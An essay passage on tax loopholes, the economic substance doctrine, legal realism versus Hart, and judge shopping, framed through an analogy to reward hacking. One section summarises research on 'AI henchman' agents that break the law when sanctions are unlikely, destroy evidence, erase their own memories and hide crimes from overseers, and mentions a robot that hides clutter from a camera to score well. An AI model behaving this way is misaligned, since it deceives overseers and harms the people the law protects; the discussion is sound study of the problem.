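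Congress can close a tax loophole retroactively. In 1986 it created an estate-tax deduction for selling shares to a company's employee stock plan, but forgot to require that the deceased had owned the shares. Jerry Carlton, an executor, bought 1.5 million shares, sold them to such a plan two days later at a loss, and saved the estate about $2.5 million in tax. A year later Congress added the missing requirement and applied it to sales already made. The Supreme Court upheld the change in *United States v. Carlton* (1994), noting that "tax legislation is not a promise". The Treasury's similar attempt against Liberty Global failed because it had skipped the public comment period, not because retroactive tax rules are forbidden in themselves.

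Taxpayers have also had general warning since *Gregory* that courts may look past the form of a transaction, and Congress has put that warning in the tax code. The warning is less reassuring when the penalty applies even to taxpayers who acted in good faith. The American Forest & Paper Association, a trade group, objected to such penalties when Liberty Global asked for a rehearing. According to Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global, Urging Tenth Circuit to Rein in Economic Substance Doctrine*, the group argued that people who rely on express provisions cannot be expected to foresee that a court will recharacterise what they did. This applies criminal law's fair notice argument to a civil penalty that resembles a fine.

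### *Summa Holdings*: when Congress makes form decisive

*Summa Holdings* is the textualists' best tax case. It involved two devices that Congress had created to lower people's taxes. The first, a domestic international sales corporation (DISC), is a shell company for exporters. The exporter pays the DISC a "commission" even if the DISC does no work, and the money reaches shareholders as a dividend without being subject to the exporter's corporate income tax. The second, a Roth individual retirement account (IRA), holds savings on which the owner has already paid tax, and the investment growth comes out tax-free. Because that is generous, Congress limits contributions. In 2008 nobody could contribute more than $5,000, and a single person earning more than $116,000 could contribute nothing.

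In 2001 the brothers James and Clement Benenson each put $3,500 into a Roth IRA. Weeks later each account paid $1,500 for shares in a new DISC, which a holding company then held for both accounts. The family's manufacturing company, Summa Holdings, paid commissions to the DISC, and the money reached the two accounts after a tax of about 33%. Between 2002 and 2008 the family moved more than $5 million this way, and each account came to hold over $3 million. Both brothers earned more than $500,000 in 2008, so neither could have contributed directly to a Roth IRA that year.

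The Commissioner of Internal Revenue agreed that every step complied with the code. He still treated the payments as dividends to Summa's main shareholders, followed by contributions above the limit. The Tax Court upheld this treatment, but the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed.

Sutton accepted that courts could look at substance. When Congress taxes "income" or allows a deduction for interest on "indebtedness", it refers to things that happen in the world, which a taxpayer cannot change by choosing a label. He borrowed a comparison from the law professor Joseph Isenbergh. A person who calls a dog a cow to collect a subsidy for cows should get nothing, but a rich person who buys real cows just to collect the subsidy still qualifies, because the statute covers cows.

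The Benensons' arrangement hid nothing for a court to uncover, because Congress had designed DISCs to receive payments with no economic substance. Congress had also considered retirement accounts that owned DISCs, and in 1989 it chose to tax their dividends instead of banning the arrangement. Sutton conceded that the resulting way around the contribution limits might be an oversight, but he thought that made no difference and left it to Congress to fix.

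He also distrusted the purpose that the Commissioner relied on. As far as his court knew, the Commissioner had never recharacterised a transaction to lower someone's tax. This one-sided practice would make sense only if the code's whole purpose were to raise as much money as possible, and a code full of credits and savings accounts plainly has other purposes.

### *Patel*: a separate question that taxpayers can still lose

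The textualist argument has also changed how courts read the word "relevant" in section 7701(o). Jones (2025), in *Patel v. Commissioner*, wrote for a unanimous Tax Court that a judge must decide separately whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant before applying the section's two tests. If failing those tests were enough to make the doctrine relevant, the word would be redundant, and courts try to give every word of a statute some effect.

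The taxpayers still lost. Sunil Patel, an eye surgeon in Texas, had set up two small captive insurers to cover his own businesses. The businesses deducted the premiums, and insurers that small owe tax only on their investment income. Over four years the businesses paid them just over $4.5 million, more than ten times what they paid for commercial policies that covered many of the same risks. The actuary changed the premiums on request, and Patel's assistant wrote to ask "what the max is that we can pay into the captive".

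Congress had told judges to decide whether the doctrine was relevant as if section 7701(o) did not exist, so Jones looked at what courts had done before 2010. They had often applied the doctrine to insurance, including in a case where a company paid premiums to its own thinly funded insurer in Bermuda, and Jones concluded that it was relevant. The Patels replied that Congress had encouraged small insurers by taxing them lightly. Jones answered that Congress had not encouraged anyone to deduct premiums for something that was not insurance.

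*Patel* therefore adds a step but leaves courts most of their power. Jones noted that judges have the same flexibility as before 2010 to find new settings in which the doctrine is relevant. A later case, *Kadau II*, accepted the holding, according to the Federal Tax Procedure Blog (2026).

### The *Liberty Global* dissent

Judge Allison Eid, dissenting in April 2026 from the Tenth Circuit decision against Liberty Global, wanted a much firmer limit. She argued that the economic substance doctrine is relevant only when the provision that grants the benefit depends on economic reality or on the taxpayer's motive. She derived this test by grouping the older cases according to the word in dispute. In *Gregory* the word was "reorganization", and in others it was "indebtedness", "loss" or the "owner" of a building. In each case, the judges had used the doctrine to decide whether the taxpayer really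 had what Congress had named.

Courts had left tax-driven choices alone when the written law supported the taxpayer. In *Cottage Savings Association v. Commissioner* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed a bank to claim losses from a sale it had made only to claim them, because the losses were real. Companies may also choose between debt and shares, or choose on a form how the tax authority will classify them, purely for tax reasons.

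Eid then examined the steps of Project Soy one at a time. The government agreed that the $2.4 billion gain was real. She said its real objection was to the timing of the sale on 28 December, three days before the end of the tax year, and people often time sales for tax reasons. She could not see how the government could call the earnings from the earlier steps artificial when it would have taxed them if the sale had come on the last day of the year.

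Her test and the majority's agree more often than the argument between them suggests.

| Case | Majority's question: did Congress intend the benefit? | Eid's question: does the provision depend on economic reality or motive? |
|---|---|---|
| *Gregory* (1935) | No: taxpayer loses | Yes, through "reorganization": taxpayer loses |
| *Summa Holdings* (2017) | Yes, as the majority reads the case: taxpayer wins | No: taxpayer wins |
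| *Patel* (2025) | No: taxpayer loses | Probably yes, since the deduction required real insurance: taxpayer loses |
| *Liberty Global* (2026) | No: taxpayer loses | Not for the steps that mattered: taxpayer wins |

The entries for *Patel* apply each test to a case that neither opinion decided. *Summa Holdings* is awkward for the majority, which distinguished it by saying that Congress had expressly allowed DISCs to do business without economic substance. That is true of DISCs, but Sutton was willing to assume that Congress never intended anyone to combine them with Roth IRAs. Eid's test fits that result more easily. It fits Project Soy less well, because it works only if a court judges each step separately, and the company planned the steps as one scheme.

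In August 2026 the Tenth Circuit refused a rehearing without giving reasons, leaving the April decision unchanged. Eid dissented again, and Judges Hartz and Tymkovich joined her. She wrote that a test based on what Congress intended leaves too much to courts and the government when taxpayers need clarity, and she cited *Patel* in support. *Patel* supports her view that a separate finding is needed, but the Tax Court did not adopt her test for making it.

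### A predictable text is also a map

Purposivists answer that clear limits help some people more than others. Advisers who are repeatedly redrafting a tax scheme need to know exactly where a tax benefit stops, but someone with an ordinary business rarely does.

Congress seems to have seen the danger when it wrote section 7701(o), since it considered listing transactions that the economic substance doctrine could never reach and decided against it. In a brief to the Tax Court in *Patel*, the Tax Law Center at NYU Law (2024) quoted the scholar Charlene Luke, who explained that a list would give tax avoiders "new building blocks for shelters". The Tenth Circuit majority had the same worry about exempting basic business transactions.

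The Tax Law Center argued that courts should always be free to ask about purpose, and that asking need not mean ruling against the taxpayer. It pointed to a company that claimed a federal credit for selling alternative fuel. Congress plainly wanted people to seek that credit, but the company had actually paid a small fee to have the fuel taken away. In Isenbergh's terms, it was claiming the subsidy without a cow. A court could discover this only by examining the facts, which an automatic exemption for energy credits would have prevented. The Tax Court rejected the Center's view that courts need not make a separate finding of relevance, though it too examined the facts at length before ruling against the Patels.

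The earlier arithmetic shows what worries each side. Suppose a scheme gains 100 if it succeeds, but loses that gain and incurs a penalty of 40 if it fails. If the scheme fits the wording of the law, it is worth the full 100 before a court that checks only the wording. If a court that considers purpose would strike it down 80% of the time, its expected value is −12 and nobody should try it. But if that court also mistakes one honest transaction in ten for a scheme, an honest company with 100 at stake can expect only (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 40) = 86, and it may give up on a deal with a thin margin.

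Textualists doubt that such mistakes would stay at one in ten. Eid called the majority's approach a "blank check" for the government to attack any transaction it dislikes. That seems too strong for a case where the company never argued that Congress wanted this result. The objection is stronger when Congress's purpose is disputed, as in *Summa Holdings*, because the government can then win by describing the purpose broadly enough.

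### Where courts can adapt and where they cannot

When the legislature has said little, a court is most like an adaptive evaluator, which can complete its standard after seeing the conduct. In a negligence case, the jury decides afterwards what reasonable care required. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts "in restraint of trade" in a few lines, and judges have developed most of American competition law from that text. Sutton contrasted its brevity with the tax code, whose drafters used "lots of language, with nearly mathematic precision".

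In tax law, how much a court can correct depends on the provision and the taxpayer's region. A judge can examine whether a claimed loss, loan or insurance policy is real, but has little to examine when Congress requires only a ticked box or a shell company. The Tax Court follows its own precedents unless the appeals court for the taxpayer's region applies a different rule, so Davis Polk expects taxpayers outside the Tenth Circuit to be able to rely on *Patel*. This regional difference may have a limited practical effect. *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026), on the Federal Tax Procedure Blog, argues that even if section 7701(o) did not cover a scheme like Project Soy, the older judge-made doctrine would still defeat it, and the penalty would still apply.

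Criminal law is the weakest example of courts interpreting law after the fact, but it is not fully fixed in advance either. The Sherman Act has both criminal and civil provisions, and in *Nash v. United States* (1913) a group of turpentine traders argued that it was too vague to support criminal charges. Justice Holmes, who later wrote the opinion overturning McBoyle's conviction over the meaning of "vehicle", rejected the argument. He wrote that people's fate often depends on whether they judge a question of degree the same way a jury later does.

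## The view that law is only a prediction of what courts will decide

Holmes wrote in *Nash* that people must sometimes guess what a court will decide. Sixteen years earlier, he had made a stronger claim to an audience of law students, that such guesses were all he meant by "the law". If he was right, textualists and purposivists are only arguing about the best way to predict a ruling, and it becomes hard to say what a loophole is a gap in.

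### Holmes and the bad man

Holmes began *The Path of the Law* (1897) by explaining that people pay lawyers to predict when courts will use the force of the state against them. Lawyers therefore keep only the facts that could change the prediction. If a client wore a white hat while making a contract, the lawyer leaves out the hat, because a court would decide the same way whatever the client wore.

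Holmes held that the law consisted of "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". In his view, to say that someone has a legal duty to do something is to predict that a court will make that person suffer for not doing it.

Holmes thought that moral words in the law, such as "right", "duty" and "malice", constantly misled lawyers about what law is. His remedy was to look at the law as a bad man would. A bad man cares nothing for his neighbours' ethics, but he wants to keep his money and stay out of jail, so he has as much reason as a good man to find out what the courts will do. He sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount. He also sees a contract as a choice, so a baker who promises a hundred loaves can either deliver them or pay damages. Holmes wrote that the duty to keep a contract means a prediction that you must pay damages if you don't keep it, "and nothing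 else".

Holmes assumed nobody would mistake this view for cynicism. He called the law the "witness and external deposit of our moral life", and he offered the bad man as an aid to studying law, not as someone to imitate.

Holmes also doubted that anyone could predict rulings by logic alone, because a judge can give any conclusion a logical form. He thought the conclusion rested on a choice between competing policies, which the judge often makes without noticing. So a lawyer who has only read the statute carefully may still predict the ruling badly.

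### Llewellyn and Frank

In the 1920s and 1930s several American lawyers developed these ideas into legal realism, which explains law more by what courts do than by rules. In *The Bramble Bush*, a book of lectures for law students, the realist Llewellyn (1930) studied precedent by looking at what judges had done about earlier cases, not what they had said about them. He compared precedent to habit, since an official roughly repeats what he or a predecessor did.

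The opening of the lectures, which a blog reposted as *What Law Business is About* (2007), contains his best-known sentence: "What these officials do about disputes is, to my mind, the law itself." He counted sheriffs, clerks and jailers as officials, as well as judges. By that definition, if tax inspectors never open a certain kind of file, their habit is part of tax law.

Llewellyn admitted that some rules have little to do with disputes. A rule that everyone must use the same tax form is for convenience, and a rule about fencing lift shafts is meant to prevent injuries. But he thought that what officials would do still mattered most, and that they acted regularly enough for lawyers to predict much of it. Where the prediction was uncertain, he thought lawyers should also study how to make the official do what they want.

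Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later became a judge, was more pessimistic about prediction. *Law and the Modern Mind* (Frank, 1930) used "law" to mean actual past decisions or guesses about future ones, always in specific lawsuits. In a preface he wrote eighteen years later, Frank divided the realists into two groups. Rule sceptics like Llewellyn distrusted the rules courts announce and hoped to find the real regularities behind them. Fact sceptics like Frank thought even perfect knowledge of the rules would not help much in predicting decisions, because most lawsuits depend on disputed facts.

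Even when a rule is clear, such as which side of the road to drive on, a lawyer in a collision case has to guess which witness a judge or jury will believe, usually before knowing who the judge or jury will be. Frank pointed out that a juror may unconsciously dislike people with thick glasses or high-pitched voices, and no theory of precedent can account for that. An appeals court can rarely correct a mistake caused by such a bias, because it sees only a printed record of the testimony.

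He worried less about cases in which the two sides agree on the facts, and thought that able lawyers usually guess the outcomes of those correctly. *Liberty Global* was nearly such a case, since the company had conceded almost everything about Project Soy except the legal question. The three appeals judges still split two to one.

### The argument that there are no loopholes

Holmes's definition leads to an argument that he did not make himself, which would dissolve the whole comparison between loopholes and reward hacking:

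1. The law on any question is whatever the courts will decide about it.
2. The words of a statute are therefore only evidence of the law, in the way that dark clouds are evidence of rain.
3. If the courts will uphold a scheme, the scheme is lawful, and the people behind it have simply followed the law.
4. If the courts will strike the scheme down, it was never lawful, and the people behind it misjudged the law.
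5. Every scheme belongs to one of these groups, so no scheme can obey the law and cheat it at the same time.

On this argument, Liberty Global was never entitled to the deduction it claimed, so it did not find a gap in the 2017 tax act. The Benenson brothers, who won in *Summa Holdings*, did not exploit a gap either, because the law allowed what they did. Reward hacking requires a score and a goal that can differ. If law has no separate score and goal, comparing it to reward hacking is a mistake, whether courts rule before or after the conduct.

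The fourth step fits the way courts talk, since the justices in *Aereo* declared what the Copyright Act had meant all along.

The first step is ambiguous, because "what the courts will decide" can mean either the eventual ruling or the best forecast when someone acts. When the union official Eugene James embezzled money, any competent lawyer would have forecast that he owed no tax on it, because the Supreme Court had not yet overruled its precedent that such money was not taxable income. If the law is the eventual ruling, James owed the tax from the beginning, though no lawyer could have told him so, but if it is the forecast, he owed nothing when he took the money. The Court in effect used the ruling to decide what counts as income and the forecast to throw out his conviction.

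A forecast also comes in degrees. If the law is a forecast, a scheme with a 30% chance of failing in court is neither lawful nor unlawful, but the third and fourth steps need a definite answer. Only the court's ruling gives one, and it comes too late for the person deciding whether to go ahead.

### The gap between a ruling and a purpose

If a defender of the argument takes "the law" to mean the eventual ruling, the argument correctly concludes that no scheme can both comply with the law and break it. But this doesn't rule out loopholes, because legislators pass statutes for a purpose, and a ruling can fail to serve that purpose.

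The robot that earns a point for each item the camera cannot see would be incapable of cheating if a "tidy" house were defined as one that scores well on the camera's test. A house with twelve items under the sofa would be tidy by definition, but the items would still be there. Defining the law as what courts decide has the same effect in *Summa Holdings*. It makes the Benensons' arrangement lawful without qualification, but it does not explain why Congress would set a $5,000 limit on contributions and also want two brothers to move more than $5 million around it.

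On the prediction theory, the gap lies between a court's ruling and the statute's purpose, rather than between the statute's wording and its purpose. The ruling plays the role that the reward played in the robot's training. A tax adviser whose fee depends on the ruling will look for schemes that courts uphold, much as training favours behaviour that scores well, and neither process checks whether the result serves the purpose.

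| Case | What the court decided | What Congress apparently wanted | Did the ruling leave a gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *McBoyle* (1931) | The vehicle-theft statute does not cover aeroplanes | To cover aeroplanes, had it thought of them | Yes, until Congress amended the statute in 1945 |
| *Summa Holdings* (2017) | The brothers may use both tax breaks together | To limit contributions to Roth accounts | Probably |
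| *Liberty Global* (2026) | The company may not take the deduction | No deduction for income that escapes US tax | No |

Holmes wrote the opinion in *McBoyle*, and he knew the difference between what his court was deciding and what the legislature would have wanted.

Holmes had drawn the same distinction in 1897, using the example of theft, where the aim is to stop people from misappropriating other people's property. For historical reasons, larceny required a wrongful taking, so a man who kept property that its owner had handed to him did not commit it. Legislatures filled that gap with a separate crime, embezzlement. A thief charged with either crime could then argue that he had really committed the other, and in some places thieves still escaped this way when Holmes was speaking. On the prediction theory, they had broken no law that a court would enforce in that case, yet Holmes described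 their escape as a failure. He wanted lawyers to refer every rule "articulately and definitely to an end which it subserves", which would make no sense if the courts' decisions were the only standard.

A statute's purpose is sometimes too indefinite for a court's ruling to conflict with it. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park. The council has in mind cars, buses and motorcycles, and has decided that quiet matters more than letting people drive there. Then a child arrives with an electric toy car. The council has never weighed quiet against children's play, so it has no aim yet on this question. A court that lets the child in completes the aim, and comparing its decision with what the council wanted cannot show that the court was wrong. The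 gap between a ruling and a statute's purpose is clear only where the legislature had settled that purpose, as with the contribution limit.

### Final and infallible

Hart also attacked the first step of the argument by comparing law to games. Players can keep score themselves by applying the game's scoring rule, and they usually agree. If they appoint an official scorer to settle disputes, the scorer's rulings are final, and in that sense "the score is what the scorer says it is". But the scoring rule stays the same, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If a drunk scorer in cricket records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though the scorer made a mistake.

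Hart imagined a different game, "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The scorer could not make a mistake, because there would be nothing to get right, and players could only guess what the scorer would do next.

The prediction theory treats law as a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. In Hart's view, courts are more like the scorer in cricket, whose rulings are final but can be wrong. Judges have much more discretion than scorers, because statutes leave many cases open and later courts follow their decisions. But most statutes have a core of clear cases that judges do not feel free to disregard. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* stresses that Hart accepted that judges exercise discretion, but denied that they have enough of it to turn a legal system into scorer's discretion.

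Justice William Brennan used to tell his new clerks that constitutional doctrine came down to five votes, a majority of the nine-member Supreme Court, according to *Eyes Scratched In*, an essay on Llewellyn's lectures. That explains well why a ruling stands, but not what a justice in the minority is doing. When Judge Eid dissented in August 2026 from the refusal to rehear *Liberty Global*, she already knew how her court had decided the case, so her opinion would have been absurd as a prediction. She was arguing that the ruling misread the statute, and she could be right even though Liberty Global had lost.

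Hart conceded that if a scorer ignores the scoring rule often enough and the players accept it, they end up playing a different game under the old name, one in which the score is whatever the scorer decides. A legal system could change in the same way if its judges stopped treating even the clearest statutes as binding. But he thought this possibility doesn't prove that law is already like that, just as the possibility of everyone breaking their promises doesn't prove that promises don't bind.

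It is easy to confuse misapplying a good rule, as a drunk scorer does, with perfectly applying a rule that rewards the wrong thing, as the robot's camera does. Hart's game shows that a court can misapply the law, which is enough to refute the claim that law is whatever courts decide. A loophole usually involves the second failure. If Sutton read the tax code correctly in *Summa Holdings*, his court made no mistake about the law, and the Benensons still got around the contribution limit.

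### What a judge would have to predict

Defining law as a prediction of what courts will decide does not help the judge who has to decide. First Things' *What Is Law?* illustrates this with a "good judge", the counterpart of the bad man. The good judge wants to decide a case according to the law, but if the law is a prediction of how that same judge will rule, the judge learns nothing from it. Judge Jackson, for example, could not have decided whether Liberty Global was entitled to its deduction by predicting whether he would allow it.

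A trial judge can forecast what the appeals court will do, and many probably try to. But the justices of the highest court have no higher court to predict, so they, at least, must decide on some other basis.

According to Hart, judges who state a rule are either covering up a free choice or describing a standard they accept. He thought they usually accept it, and that this makes their decisions predictable. Someone watching chess can likewise predict that players will move a bishop diagonally, because the players follow the rule. The prediction would be unreliable if the players were all trying to predict one another.

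He added that courts could not exist without rules. A judge's order differs from a stranger's opinion because rules give the judge authority to decide, and those rules cannot be predictions of what the judge will decide.

### The internal point of view

Hart's broadest objection was that Holmes's bad man understands only part of what a law is. In another chapter of the same book, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart described a man robbed by a gunman. The man was obliged to hand over his money, since the gunman would have shot him otherwise. But nobody would say that he had an obligation to hand it over, because the threat of harm explains why he acted without giving him a duty.

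A person can also have a duty without facing any threat of punishment. Suppose a man must report for military service, but he has bribed the police and the court and has no chance of being punished. If having a duty just meant being likely to suffer for disobedience, saying that he still has a duty to report would be a contradiction. But people often say such things and understand each other.

The same objection applies to undetected tax schemes. In the earlier calculation, the tax authority finds only 40% of the schemes of a certain kind. A bad man would treat the other 60% as lawful, because no court will look at them. Few people would accept that a taxpayer owes less tax because the authority didn't find the scheme.

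Hart called the missing element the internal point of view, which means treating a rule as a standard to follow and not only as a forecast of sanctions. A visitor who watches a crossing for long enough can learn that traffic stops when the light turns red. The visitor sees the light as a sign that cars will stop, much as clouds are a sign of rain, while the drivers see it as a reason to stop and to criticise anyone who doesn't. Hart accepted that every society contains some people who think like the visitor, or like Holmes's bad man, but he objected that the prediction theory describes only them.

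Hart's objections still leave many cases where prediction matters, and cases involving loopholes tend to be among them. He wrote that when the wording of a rule doesn't settle a case, often the most anyone can usefully offer is "a guarded prediction of what the courts will do". An adviser asked about Project Soy in 2018 was in that position.

### Leiter's reply for the realists

Hart's objections seem strong, but the philosopher Brian Leiter thinks the legal realists never held the view Hart attacked. On his reading, they were trying to explain how judges decide contested cases, not to define the word "law", and they found that the written rules explained less than judges claimed. In *What is a realist theory of law?* he compares legal realists to Thucydides and Machiavelli, who described how politics really works. He argues that realists should rely only on the kinds of explanation that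 succeed in the empirical sciences.

A theory of what causes judges to rule as they do can be true whatever the word "law" means. It also doesn't imply that judges should decide cases by predicting their own rulings. A doctor can predict that a patient will choose surgery without suggesting that the patient should base the choice on that prediction.

Frank's preface supports Leiter. Frank wrote that he had "seriously blundered" by defining law at all, and that he should have written directly about court decisions, how far lawyers can predict them, and how to improve them. He also denied ever thinking that courts were free to ignore statutes or precedents. Holmes is harder to classify. In *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, Luban (1997) argues that later readers distort *The Path of the Law* when they treat it as an early version of Hart or Frank, and that Holmes's taste for radical language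 made him overstate his conclusions.

Llewellyn's sentence about officials is the hardest evidence for this reading to explain, because it looks like a definition. Green (2011), in *Leiter on the Legal Realists*, distinguishes two prediction theories that might lie behind such statements. One reduces the law to individual judgments. The other reduces it to regularities in how judges and other officials behave, and Green suggests that the realists' support for this second theory indirectly vindicates Leiter. The second theory also accounts better for a single odd ruling, which could depart from the regularity. *Getting Real or Staying Positive* (2016) likewise attributes much of the present confusion to a failure to identify what kind of scepticism about rules the realists held, and traces the standard account of that scepticism to Hart.

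Leiter's reading removes the first step of the argument against loopholes. If realists never claimed that law is whatever courts decide, their work gives no reason to think that every scheme is either simply lawful or simply unlawful. Their actual claims raise a different problem for the comparison with reward hacking, because if the text only weakly influences contested rulings, someone who studies only the text misses most of what determines them.

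How often this happens depends on how many cases are contested. According to Schauer (2008), Hart thought the realists' basic mistake was treating the hard cases that people litigate as typical of law. People rarely go to court over whether a car is a vehicle. Leiter can accept this, since the realists, as he reads them, were explaining the hard cases. For loopholes, though, the hard cases matter most, because a new scheme is likely to be a hard case if anyone challenges it.

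### AI systems that treat law as a forecast

Hart's distinction now matters in practice to people who design AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer as a person would. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent loyal to whoever instructs it should do when breaking the law would help that person. They call an agent that would break the law an "AI henchman". A law-following AI would refuse, whether someone orders an illegal act or an illegal act is just the easiest way to do the job.

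A henchman obeys the law whenever the expected downside of disobeying outweighs the benefit, which is how Holmes's bad man decides. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who drives carefully within the speed limit because arriving a little sooner is not worth the risk of a police search. They add that Holmes's character may be too respectable for the comparison. Holmes's baker pays damages for the missing loaves, whereas a henchman might obstruct efforts to collect damages. Luban calls a person who would do that the "very bad man".

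The formula for the value of a scheme shows why the difference matters. With the earlier gain of 100 and penalty of 40, a scheme that has an 80% chance of failing is worth −12, and a henchman would advise against it. If the agent can lower that chance to 50%, the scheme is worth 30. The improvement of 42 is the same whether the agent changes the transaction to comply with the law or destroys the documents that would expose the scheme. An agent with only a forecast of sanctions has no reason to prefer one to the other, except that it might be caught destroying documents.

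Raising the penalty from 40 to 200 will stop more schemes, since a scheme is worth trying only if its chance of failure is below 33%, instead of 71%. But it also makes concealment more valuable for the schemes still worth trying, because each percentage point off the chance of failure is worth 3 instead of 1.4.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect henchmen to be good at concealment. Henchmen might erase their own memories, work through layers of software that hide who is responsible, or keep their crimes secret even from their clients, who could then honestly deny knowing anything. They also wouldn't fear prison or be tempted to testify in exchange for a lighter sentence. O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about government, where legal immunities often protect both officials and the state. There the penalty in the formula may be close to zero, and the henchman replaces a human official who might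 have refused an illegal order.

As an alternative, they propose designing agents that behave as if they took Hart's internal point of view. They leave open whether an AI system could really have that point of view, because the proposal requires only the behaviour. They argue that bad agents, unlike bad people, are avoidable because people design agents and can refuse to deploy the ones that fail. This argument rests on legal theory rather than tests, so it doesn't establish that training can reliably produce such an agent. The household robot example is a reason for caution, because training still favoured hiding things under the sofa when an inspector checked there in 30% of runs. Penalties that depend on detection would probably produce a henchman, so a developer who wants a different kind of agent has to reward it some other way.

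An agent that takes law seriously may still use loopholes, because a law-following AI only has to refuse what is illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues note that Alschuler, in *The Descending Trail* (1997), blames the bad man's outlook for the belief that exploiting loopholes is unproblematic. But a law-following AI could also have recommended the Benensons' arrangement, since every step complied with the tax code and the court upheld it. Asked about Project Soy in 2018, it would have had to estimate how a court would read the statute, just as a henchman would. It could not have improved its client's odds by hiding the evidence, but it would have needed a further instruction, about purposes as well as law, to turn Project Soy down.

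## The view that the gaming moves from the text to the judge

Lawyers have many lawful ways to improve a client's odds in court. People who hold the fourth view of the comparison think these undo much of what courts add by interpreting law after the fact. They argue that once judges look past the wording of a statute, nobody can rely on the wording alone, so people with money at stake start trying to influence the judges.

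So far, the schemer has had to accept *p*, the chance that a court strikes the scheme down. Suppose instead that three judges might hear the case, and that the schemer's chances of winning before them are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The schemer's overall chance is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.5 if the court picks a judge at random, but 0.8 if the schemer can pick. With the earlier gain of 100 and penalty of 40, picking the judge raises the scheme's value from 30 to 72, although the statute and the scheme are the same.

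This works even if none of the three judges is corrupt, as long as they disagree. If each would strike the scheme down 95% of the time, choosing among them would gain nothing, so this kind of gaming works best in hard cases.

Choosing the judge is the most visible way to game a court's judgment, but a party can also choose which disputes reach judgment, shape what the judge reads and hears, or change who the judges are.

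### Choosing the judge

Forum shopping means choosing the court or judge most likely to rule in one's favor. It is easiest where a court announces in advance which judge will hear a case. The Northern District of Texas, a federal trial court, assigns cases by division, and some of its divisions have a single judge. In Amarillo that judge is Matthew Kacsmaryk, whose docket has filled with challenges from conservative litigants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Drops Push to Curb Judge Shopping After GOP Backlash* (2024).

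*How more than 100 lawsuits against Biden fueled Ken Paxton’s rise* (Klibanoff, 2026) describes how the Texas attorney general used friendly judges across the state. Over four years, his office filed more than 100 suits asking them to block President Biden's policies nationwide. Texas led almost four times as many such suits as any other state. One suit ended a 2024 rule that would have given overtime pay to more than 4 million low-wage workers, and the judge in that case had once worked in the attorney general's office.

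Under President Trump, the federal government has begun to file in the Northern District too. In KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O’Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026), New York Times reporter Mattathias Schwartz, who had studied the court, said the administration calls individual judges "rogue" when they block its policies. He said it complains much less, or not at all, when a single judge in north Texas rules in its favor.

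Litigants on both sides of American politics look for sympathetic courts. In north Texas they can target particular judges with unusual precision, though this depends on the division. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Special Order No. 3-359* (2026), the Dallas division assigns most civil cases at random among ten judges, none of whom gets more than 12%. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Judge Pittman Wants Proof Lawsuits Belong in His Courtroom* reports that in Fort Worth, Judge Pittman hears nearly half of all cases and Chief Judge O'Connor hears most of the rest.

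### Courts that compete for cases

Judges may respond to forum shopping by trying to attract more cases, which Klerman and Reilly call forum selling (*Forum Selling*, 2016). The plaintiff usually picks the court, so a judge who wants more cases has to please plaintiffs. Most judges may not want more cases, but a few who do are enough to matter, because plaintiffs will bring their cases to them.

Their main example is patent litigation in the Eastern District of Texas, which has no large city and no major technology firms. At the time, a patent owner could sue in almost any federal district if the defendant sold its products nationwide. The Eastern District was outside the top ten for patent cases as late as 2003.

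| Share of US patent cases | 2007 | 2010 | 2012 | 2014 | First half of 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern District of Texas | 13% | 10% | 23% | 28% | 44% |
| District of Delaware | 6% | 9% | 18% | 19% | 8% |
| Northern District of California | 5% | 6% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The jump between 2010 and 2012 comes partly from how cases are counted. Patent owners in east Texas used to sue many unrelated companies in a single case, so in 2010 the district had 10% of the cases but 25% of the defendants. Congress banned the practice in September 2011. On the last day before the ban, patent owners filed 50 suits against 800 defendants. Afterwards they sued the companies in separate cases in the same court.

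Plaintiffs there could choose a judge as well as a district. They picked a division from a drop-down menu in the electronic filing system, and a public order set out each judge's share of that division's cases. In 2006, a plaintiff who picked Marshall had a 70% chance of getting Judge T. John Ward. In the three-judge example, a 70% chance of getting the friendliest judge, with the rest split evenly between the other two, raises the party's chance from 0.5 to 0.665, which is a little over half the benefit of a free choice.

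Ward said of his early years as a judge, "I sought out patent cases." When he retired in 2011, plaintiffs moved to Judge Davis in Tyler, and later to Ward's successor, Judge Gilstrap. These moves suggest that plaintiffs were choosing judges, since a town's jurors do not change when a judge retires, though some lawyers attribute the district's popularity to juries that favour patent owners.

The judges mainly offered plaintiffs procedural advantages. A company accused of infringing a patent often asks for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, because patent owners win more than 60% of trials but only 29% of summary judgments. Klerman and Reilly found that summary judgment ended 0.8% of patent cases in the Eastern District and 3.7% elsewhere. Plaintiffs chose the court, so part of that gap could reflect the kind of case they brought there. But several of the district's judges required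 only patent litigants to ask permission in a five-page letter before requesting summary judgment.

Federal judges have fixed salaries and jobs for life, so it is odd that they would want the extra work. Klerman and Reilly suggest that they are motivated by prestige and a wish to help the local economy. In *Why Do Judges Compete for Cases?*, Gugliuzza and Anderson (2025) model the incentives and note that scholars have documented such competition in areas from bankruptcy to antitrust. A rush of forum-shopped cases may harm other people in the same court, and *Forum Crowding* studies its effects on, for example, civil rights plaintiffs and criminal defendants.

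Large bankruptcies show the same concentration. A company can file for bankruptcy wherever one of its affiliates already has a case, so having a subsidiary in the right place may be enough to get the court it wants. Levitin (2022), in *Purdue's Poison Pill*, found that three of the country's 375 bankruptcy judges handled the cases of 57% of the large public companies that went bankrupt in 2020.

Competition between courts is harmful when only one side chooses the court. When two companies sign a contract, though, they can choose the court together, and neither knows which of them will end up suing, so they have reason to name one that is quick and fair. New York set up a commercial division with expert judges to attract that kind of business.

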